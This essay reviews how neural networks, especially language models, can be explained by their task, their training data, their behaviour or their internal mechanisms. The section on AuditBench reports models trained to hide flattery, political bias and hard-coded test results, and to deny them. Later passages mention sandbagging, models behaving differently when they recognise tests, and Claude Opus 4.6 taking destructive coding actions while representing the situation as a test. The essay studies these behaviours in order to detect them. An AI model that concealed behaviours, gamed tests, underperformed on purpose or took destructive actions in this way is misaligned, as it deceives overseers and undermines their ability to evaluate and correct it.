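In the title of "Embers of Autoregression" (2023), autoregression means predicting each word from the ones before it, and the "embers" are the traces it leaves in other tasks. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve. One task was to decode a message in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and that people use online to hide spoilers.

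They began with 100 sentences from a news site. To make less probable versions, they replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make the least probable versions. The procedure for decoding a message is the same in every case. These are some of GPT-4's results, with the counting figures from Ku and colleagues:

| Task | More common case | Less common case |
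|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | probable sentence: 51% | improbable sequence: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | probable answer: 97% | improbable answer: 53% |
| Count letters | 30 letters: 97% | 29 letters: 17% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | usual rules: 42% | rare variant: 23% |
| Encode in rot-13 | probable sentence: 21% | improbable sequence: 11% |

The mistakes could be fluent. For a message in a cipher with a shift of 12, which is far rarer online than rot-13, the correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it could not multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

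McCoy and colleagues also asked the models to spell 1,000 single-token words, and both spelled nearly all of them correctly. A lack of information about spelling therefore can't explain much of the difficulty.

Here, analyzing the task led to better predictions than comparing GPT-4 with a serial computer. If GPT-4 were running a decoding program, it should have done equally well on all these sentences, because such a program moves letters without regard to what they spell. The task analysis predicted that some cases would be harder than others, not that models could never do them. McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts and acknowledged that asking for step-by-step work could raise the scores.

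### Models trained to reason

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had extra training in solving problems by writing out a chain of thought. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It did far better than earlier models on the rarer versions of tasks. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

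Some differences appeared only on harder tasks. The model o1 sorted words about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but did better with alphabetical order when every word in the list began with "i". It also wrote more reasoning tokens for improbable answers, and for rare ciphers and acronyms even when it handled them as accurately as common ones.

McCoy and colleagues see this as support for their method, because o1 was trained both to reason and, presumably, to predict text. That is reasonable, but the second test was less demanding than the first, because an explanation that includes two kinds of training with opposing effects can fit many mixtures of success and failure. To predict a particular mixture, we would need to know how strongly each kind of training affects the model.

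Familiar problems still seem easier for some recent models. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), average accuracy was 96% on standard probability exercises but 59% on counterintuitive ones, many of which need no advanced mathematics. Models that wrote out their reasoning generally did better. The counterintuitive problems also mislead people, so their rarity in the training data may only partly explain the lower accuracy.

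Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a broader dispute about explaining reasoning models by their training. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suspects these models do "approximate retrieval", combining steps that resemble ones from their training. This would help explain why they have improved so much in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and training can reward the correct ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that some well-known failures came from a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models.

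In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. A model could perhaps do this by combining familiar steps in a new way, so the result doesn't refute Kambhampati. But if retrieval can produce a proof that nobody had written, the term "retrieval" explains little unless we can use it to predict which problems such a model will fail to solve.

### Symbols as a description of the task

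Studying the task can also suggest what a network should represent. For example, knowing the mixture of topics in a document helps a network predict the rest of the document. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2025) found that language models encode such mixtures, as identified by a standard statistical method. This is good evidence for starting with the task, although the researchers still had to look inside the models to confirm the prediction.

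*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* takes a similar approach to logic, grammar and computer code. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 writes have a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shares, though people used to argue that only a system that manipulates symbols could keep producing new combinations of familiar parts. The paper proposes that symbolic systems correctly describe the problem and networks closely approximate the solution by other means.

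On this view, a formal rule can belong to either level. "If all sparrows fly and Abe is a sparrow, then Abe flies" might describe the right answer to a question, or it might be a step that someone takes to reach it. Behaviour that follows the rule fits both descriptions, so mistakes are more informative. Both people and language models are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable, which we wouldn't expect if they applied only the rules of logic.

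The claim that networks approximate symbolic systems has to mean more than that they usually give the same answers as those systems, or every fairly accurate network would approximate every set of rules for its task. The paper leaves open whether networks implement symbolic systems, do something entirely different or fall somewhere in between. It calls for research on the networks' mechanisms to settle the question.

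### The recipe instead of the weights

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) proposes explaining a network by its architecture, objective and learning rule. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and people can read and understand that code. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say in a few sentences how it tells a cat from a dog.

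Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding an ability requires a short description of it, and that some abilities have no such description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long written books about Go, but no one has found a short set of rules for playing it as well as the best programs. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not easily compress networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 adjustable values, and even the compressed networks were unintelligible.

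They argue that this is because the world is full of details that don't follow from anything simpler. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. A network with as much knowledge has to store all of it. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but the cells of a brain may each be different and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

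An engineer who knows a network's learning rule and objective can build a network for a new task, while someone who has only the trained weights can do little except use them for the original task. Lillicrap and Kording also accept that people may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks.

Their argument shows that any complete description of such a network must be long, but a description of how the network uses the information it stores could still be short. For example, a model may store thousands of unrelated facts about balloons and still use the same attention heads to find the relevant word in a text. The copying program that Huang and colleagues recovered is short because it describes how tokens move, not everything they mean.

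The recipe also seems short partly because it leaves out the training data, which Lillicrap and Kording agree nobody can convey in full. The Caesar argument relies on this omitted data. Together, the data and the recipe cover almost everything that goes into a network, but neither shows which of the possible solutions training found.

### The same predictions by different routes

Different algorithms can compute the same function, as the rival methods for modular addition do. *surprisal is Not a Theory* looks for such differences in three language models of similar size. It uses data in which people completed 3,085 sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", with a word of their own. The final predictions of GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92, and both models agreed moderately well with people's answers.

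The researchers then applied each model's final matrix to its earlier layers, to see which word the model would have predicted there. In Pythia, the words people had chosen became gradually more probable from layer to layer. In GPT-2 and a third model, RoBERTa, their probability changed sharply at the last layer. The models therefore reach similar predictions in different ways, at least as this method measures them. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same table to represent input tokens and to predict tokens, while Pythia uses separate ones. An earlier layer could contain the right prediction in a form that the final matrix doesn't convert into the right word.

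A network may also learn a different function from the one its designers intended. For example, the variable-tracking model that Wu and colleagues trained kept a shortcut that depended on the length of the training programs. This shortcut doesn't follow from the rules of the programming language. Someone who noticed that every training program had the same length might have suspected a shortcut, but would still have had to test the model to find out which one it had learned.

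People generally take longer to read surprising words, and language models are good at measuring how surprising a word is. *Across the Levels of Analysis* (Nair and Phillips, 2026) compares the enthusiasm for this measure with the enthusiasm for a 1960s theory that predicted a sentence's difficulty from the number of grammatical transformations needed to produce it. That theory left some lasting results but failed as a general account.

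Nair and Phillips give several cases where probabilities aren't enough. Language models tend to confuse words that merely go together with words the context leads us to expect. They also fail to match people's responses to sentences in which two characters swap roles, and to some sentences that seem grammatical but aren't. Nair and Phillips conclude that probabilities show which words are predictable, but not how people process them. Similarly, a table of a neural network's output probabilities wouldn't show how the network calculated them.

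### An explanation that fits everything

Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, finds a problem even if we ask only about the computational level. The theory holds that a word's difficulty rises in a straight line with its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, after an adjustment for the context. But for almost any pattern of difficulty $d$, we can construct probabilities that fit:

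$$q(\text{word}\mid\text{context}) = \frac{e^{-d(\text{word}\mid\text{context})}}{\sum_{w} e^{-d(w\mid\text{context})}}$$

If only two words can come next, with difficulties of 1 and 3, the formula gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and surprisals of 0.13 and 2.13. Each surprisal is 0.87 less than the difficulty, so the theory fits perfectly, but it would fit just as well if the difficulties were swapped.

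Cotterell compares this to the phrase "survival of the fittest", which is circular if "fittest" just means "those that survive". Biologists avoid the circularity by judging fitness from an animal's body and surroundings. Reading researchers avoided it, often without saying so, by taking their probabilities from a large collection of text. Better models of text should then have predicted reading times better, but they did so only up to a point, after which larger models did worse. Cotterell therefore thinks the probabilities should come from independent facts about readers, such as the limits of their memory.

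Explanations of language models can become circular in the same way. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) describes a way to infer a model's prior from its answers. Cheng and colleagues gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked how far a cipher had shifted them. Random strings contain no evidence for any of the 26 possible shifts, so any preference must come from the model. Each model preferred some shifts, and the preferences differed between models. The paper treats the prior as a summary of behaviour, not as something stored inside the network.

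Describing a model's preference for a certain shift as a prior is a useful summary, but it only restates the result unless the prior also predicts something else, such as the model's mistakes on real messages, or comes from another source. In the original tests of GPT-4, McCoy and colleagues estimated that rot-13 was about 60 times as common online as a shift of two. The estimate did not depend on GPT-4's mistakes, so those mistakes could be used to test the explanation.

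### What the task and the data can answer

If we know a network's task, we know what counts as a correct answer and why training would reward it. If we also know the training data, we can explain why the network can recall one fact and not another, and predict which kinds of question it will get wrong more often. The task and training data are usually the best available explanation of why a network continues *Julius Caesar* in a particular way.

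*Meeting in the Dark Room* (2017) observes that Bayesian rational analysis addresses only computational-level questions. It doesn't specify the steps a network takes or predict what will happen if someone changes one of its parts. For example, the training data might explain why a model often fails to name the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, since few texts ask for her that way. But it wouldn't predict Biran and colleagues' finding that copying activations from a later layer into an earlier one can correct such mistakes.

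Ku and colleagues suggest comparing a network's behaviour with the ideal solution to find the behaviour that needs another kind of explanation. For example, the probabilities of an event and of its opposite must add up to one, but GPT-4's estimates systematically did not. Probability theory shows that this is a mistake but does not explain its cause. The cause could be a general feature of how the model handles numbers or something it learned from people's inconsistent estimates.

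Whether people need to know how a network produces its answers depends on what they want to do with it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in Quanta Magazine that researchers use AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins without knowing which statistical patterns it relies on. If someone can check each answer, an account of the task may be enough. Otherwise, people have to rely on the network continuing to work on new inputs, and they may not be able to tell from its task and training whether it uses a sound procedure or a shortcut.

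## What behaviour can and cannot show about mechanism

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply in a table. Its programmers have written out all the sensible conversations of a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Anyone judging it by its replies would think it was intelligent, but the only intelligence is that of the programmers. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

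We can tell that a language model isn't a full table of this kind without looking inside it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs of just 20 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 100 trillion entries. Block's machine could leave out most of these inputs because they are gibberish. But even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, the table would need $10^{20}$ entries, or more than 400 million for every weight in MiniMax-M2.

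A network's size and evidence that it handles new inputs sensibly therefore rule out one mechanism, but they don't show which compact procedure the network uses. The clock and pizza algorithms are both compact, and so are the overlapping heuristics that language models use for arithmetic. A network can also combine a general procedure with a short list of exceptions. In networks that the ALTA compiler produces, a rule takes one hidden unit, so a large model has plenty of room for a rule such as "if this phrase appears, give a different answer".

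### Where tests run out

Testers can easily miss such an exception, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose they draw $n$ inputs at random from the kind the network will meet in use, and it gets them all right. If it really fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After a million correct answers, the testers can be fairly confident that the network fails on fewer than three inputs in a million. That is good enough for many uses, but a network that answers a billion questions a day could fail 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, so it doesn't apply when someone deliberately searches for inputs that make the network fail.

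For any finite set of tests, we can describe a second network that gives the same answers on all of them and different answers elsewhere. This alone is a weak objection to generalising from tests, since it applies equally to every scientific law. It becomes serious when there is a reason to expect the network to behave differently outside the tests. Training may have favoured a shortcut that happens to work on the test inputs, someone may have trained the network to hide something, or the network may respond to signs of a test.

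Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of a weakness that ordinary testing didn't reveal. CLIP is a network that learned to match pictures with the text that accompanied them online. It can recognize an apple, but if someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on the apple, CLIP classifies it as a phone. Researchers could explain and predict such mistakes once they found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. Kästner and Crook point out that a similar weakness would be dangerous in an airport weapons scanner.

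Examining the neurons suggested what to test, but the test itself needed only a pen and a piece of paper. Someone who knew that pictures online often contain writing might have guessed the weakness without examining the neurons. The example therefore supports looking inside networks to find useful tests more than it supports replacing tests with mechanistic descriptions.

Tests are also less reliable if a model recognizes them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a study of models that often reasoned about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they were misleading about how often each one would misbehave.

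### Models trained to hide something

One way to compare behavioural and internal evidence is to give models a hidden behaviour and see which methods uncover it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each given one of 14 such behaviours. Some versions always flattered the user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

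Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, one for each pairing of 14 behaviours with four combinations of training. They taught half the models their behaviour with sample conversations and the other half with invented documents that described it. They then trained all of them not to confess, using only examples of good concealment for half of each group and also penalizing confessions for the other half.

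The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In each attempt, it questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

Some tools changed only how the investigator obtained text from the model. The investigator could write the beginning of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside the chat format. These tools helped only when another model generated many varied inputs for them. Other tools used the model's activations, for example by breaking them into features with a sparse autoencoder or by adding a vector meant to make the model more honest.

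| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. For models with the stricter training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did harm because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

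In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator using chat alone found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, but the best behavioural tools raised it to 15. No internal tool helped with the models that were always positive towards Anthropic researchers. When made to write the user's messages, these models wrote as people who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

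These results are good evidence that unusual inputs can uncover behaviour that ordinary conversation misses. They are weaker evidence about mechanism, because the investigator's task was to find out what a model does, not how it does it. The investigator also failed to use some of the internal evidence. For example, some models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind today's best models, and they might do better with the same evidence.

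However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave internal traces that are easier to find than those of a behaviour that develops on its own.

In one experiment, people tried to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, but access to the models' inputs and outputs wasn't enough. This is expected, because a model that conceals an ability perfectly gives the same answers as one that lacks it. Testers have to find an input that makes the model reveal the ability, or examine the network itself.

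### Explaining without a wiring diagram

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that scientists can use a network to understand something about the world without knowing how the network works. She thinks the main obstacle is usually a lack of evidence linking the model to what it models. A network that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles can add to doctors' understanding because they have independent evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with disease. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs adds much less, even if it is no more opaque, because there is no comparable evidence that facial features are connected with orientation.

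This is a good reply to the claim that opaque networks are useless for science, but it is about understanding melanomas, not networks. The link can also depend on the mechanism. Suppose doctors often photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler, and the network learns to detect rulers. What doctors know about moles then no longer supports its answers. Researchers could discover the problem by examining the network, or simply by cropping the rulers out of the pictures and checking whether its answers change.

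Behavioural experiments can sometimes reveal part of a mechanism. In the nineteenth century, researchers found that people could match almost any coloured light by mixing three others in the right amounts, but that two weren't enough. The simplest explanation is that the eye reduces each light to three numbers. Physiologists confirmed in the 1960s that the human eye has three kinds of colour receptor. The matching experiments had correctly suggested the number of kinds, but not what they were made of. Similarly, a sudden drop in a network's accuracy on longer or shorter inputs can be a sign that it is using a shortcut, even before anyone has found the parts responsible.

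Mechanistic accounts can also be too large or too narrow to be much help. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Kelly, 2026) describes the circuit that a small GPT-2 model uses to supply the recipient's name in sentences about giving. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups, and it explains how the model completes only one kind of sentence. Someone who only wants to know which name the model will give can find out much more easily by running the model.

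An internal account may also look convincing when it is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis didn't correct for the number of places it tested, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. If each of 100,000 places has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeming to respond when it doesn't, about 100 will seem to respond.

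Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. This is a reason to treat internal evidence as carefully as behavioural evidence, but not to ignore it.

### Philosophers who ask for mechanism

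Kästner and Crook accept that people can explain single decisions without understanding the whole network. One popular method, LIME, fits a simple model around a decision to identify the parts of the input that mattered most. But they argue that even a large collection of such explanations wouldn't let us predict how the network will respond to something new. For that, we need to know its functional organisation, which is what its parts do and how they work together. They recommend studying networks the way biologists study organisms.

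In support, they cite a draft of the European Union's AI Act, which would require people who oversee high-risk systems to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of those systems. Under this wording, overseers must know what a system can do, but they need to know its mechanism only if there is no other way to find its limits.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations from layer to layer. The program that pairs $x_1$ with $x_3$ is only behaviourally faithful to the small network that compares four binary digits.

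Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network that we know only from its outputs to an oracle. If an oracle has usually been right, we have a reason to believe it, but we can't judge its reasoning. If we know the steps that led to an answer, we can check whether they support it. This is useful when no one can check the answer directly.

But this works only if people can follow the steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it. The copying program that Huang and colleagues recovered supports the principle. Arithmetic in language models is a harder case, because a person can understand each heuristic but can hardly keep thousands of them in mind.

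Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use internal evidence to ask whether language models understand anything. They argue that knowing a model's training task tells us little about how it performs that task. They describe three kinds of understanding, each building on the one before:

- conceptual understanding, which connects different descriptions or appearances of the same thing;
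- state-of-the-world understanding, which connects things into facts and keeps track of changes;
- principled understanding, which replaces many separate facts with a rule that covers them.

A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers strengthened this feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge, even when someone asked about food at McDonald's. The feature therefore affects what the model writes.

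Beckmann and Queloz also discuss grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later learns to handle new ones. Its internal complexity often falls as this happens, which suggests that it has replaced memorized examples with a rule. The network may answer the training examples correctly both before and after the change, so a behavioural test must include new examples to detect it. Grokking is thus a reason to choose tests carefully as well as to look inside the network. However, even perfect answers to new examples might not reveal which rule the network has learned.

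Kelly argues that nobody has yet found the right algorithmic-level description of language models. Kelly compares calling them pattern-matching engines to calling a river gravity acting on water. Both descriptions are true, but neither explains the resulting structure. Describing a model as a predictor of sequences explains many of its errors but not its internal features. Describing it as a set of circuits lists its parts without a theory of how the whole works. Describing it as something like a mind makes it hard to explain why an ability can disappear when someone rewords the question.

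Kelly proposes that language models are systems of "representational compression" that preserve the statistical structure of their training text but lose the connection between a statement and the evidence for it. A model that cites a realistic but nonexistent paper would be an example.

Kelly is right that no good algorithmic description of a whole language model exists, although researchers have found such descriptions for single tasks. But compression is too general to replace the missing description. It applies equally to a network that follows variable assignments and to one that relies on a shortcut, so it can't explain why they give different answers. Kelly presents the paper only as an outline of what a theory must explain.

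### From full explanation to partial tools

Two leading research teams no longer have fully explaining neural networks as their main aim. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team's main goal had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

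Lindsey's reasons don't favour relying on behaviour alone. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from what the models write. Researchers investigating a model's unwanted actions also often need to know what it was representing when it acted. The team therefore needs more internal evidence, but can't wait for it to be complete.

One of the most promising partial tools translates activations into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make two modified copies of a language model. The first receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second receives only the description and produces a vector $\hat{h}(z)$, which should be as close as possible to the original. Training reduces the average of

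$$\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$$

so a description counts as good if it contains enough information to reconstruct the activation. The trained systems recovered between 60% and 80% of the variation in activations. The two copies could in principle have developed a private code, but the reconstructions were nearly as good after someone paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French.

Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. This behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model had worked out the answer before using the tool or recalculated it after seeing a suspicious result. The descriptions suggested that it already had 491 before it used the tool and later went back to it. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, supported this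 explanation.

Such descriptions can also help find a common cause behind several behaviours. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, all caused by one hidden motive. Without access to the training data, an investigator with the descriptions found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for investigators without them, even when they had other internal tools. The investigator with the descriptions still failed in most attempts, but internal evidence may have been more useful here than in AuditBench because the task was to find why the model behaved as it did, rather than only what it did.

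A description of an activation is only part of a mechanistic description, because it may identify what the network represents at one point but not how it got there or what it does next. The description may also be false. These descriptions sometimes mention phrases that don't appear in the model's input text, and their claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than their claims about the text.

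Researchers can test a description of a model's activations by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the difference between the two versions into a vector and added it to the activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

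Some researchers still think a much fuller account is possible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread important early evidence for superposition, and that they can understand most neurons directly. A preliminary survey of Qwen3-32B estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), Mowshowitz calls this work important but thinks some reactions to it were exaggerated. If the estimate is right, researchers will be able to list a model's parts much more easily, but they will still have to explain how the parts work together.

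The two teams' decisions are evidence that complete mechanistic descriptions are too hard to obtain for present needs, but they don't show that such descriptions are impossible. The early results from translation tools suggest that incomplete descriptions can still be useful.

### Prediction, control, assurance and explanation

People may not need to know anything about a network's mechanism to predict how it will behave on familiar inputs. A long record of its behaviour is usually a better guide than any mechanistic description now available, and rational analysis can suggest where mistakes are likely. Knowing the mechanism becomes more useful when the inputs are new, because it can suggest differences that earlier tests didn't cover.

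To control a network, people need something they can change to get the effect they want, but it doesn't have to be inside the network. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language. This led researchers to training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language. Engineers can correct such examples without knowing which attention heads produced the Russian.

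Assurance is harder because it requires confidence about inputs that nobody has tried. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, points out that AI goes unused in many safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. Safety tests provide weaker assurance if the model internally represents the situation as a likely test. In one test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while writing code, descriptions of its activations suggested that it did this in 16% of cases, although it never mentioned being tested.

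Tools that explain only part of a network can reveal a problem like this, but they can't rule out others. A guarantee based on mechanism would require an account of every part of the network that could cause the dangerous behaviour, though not of everything else the network does. No one has such an account of a large language model. For now, people have to combine behavioural tests and internal monitoring with limits outside the network, such as restrictions on which files it can delete.

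The right level of scientific explanation depends on the question. An account of the task can explain why GPT-4 decoded common ciphers better than rare ones. To explain how a network does modular addition, we need to know its algorithm, but not the value of every weight. We can't tell from correct answers alone whether that algorithm is the Clock or the Pizza, so Zhong and colleagues also had to examine the inside of the network.
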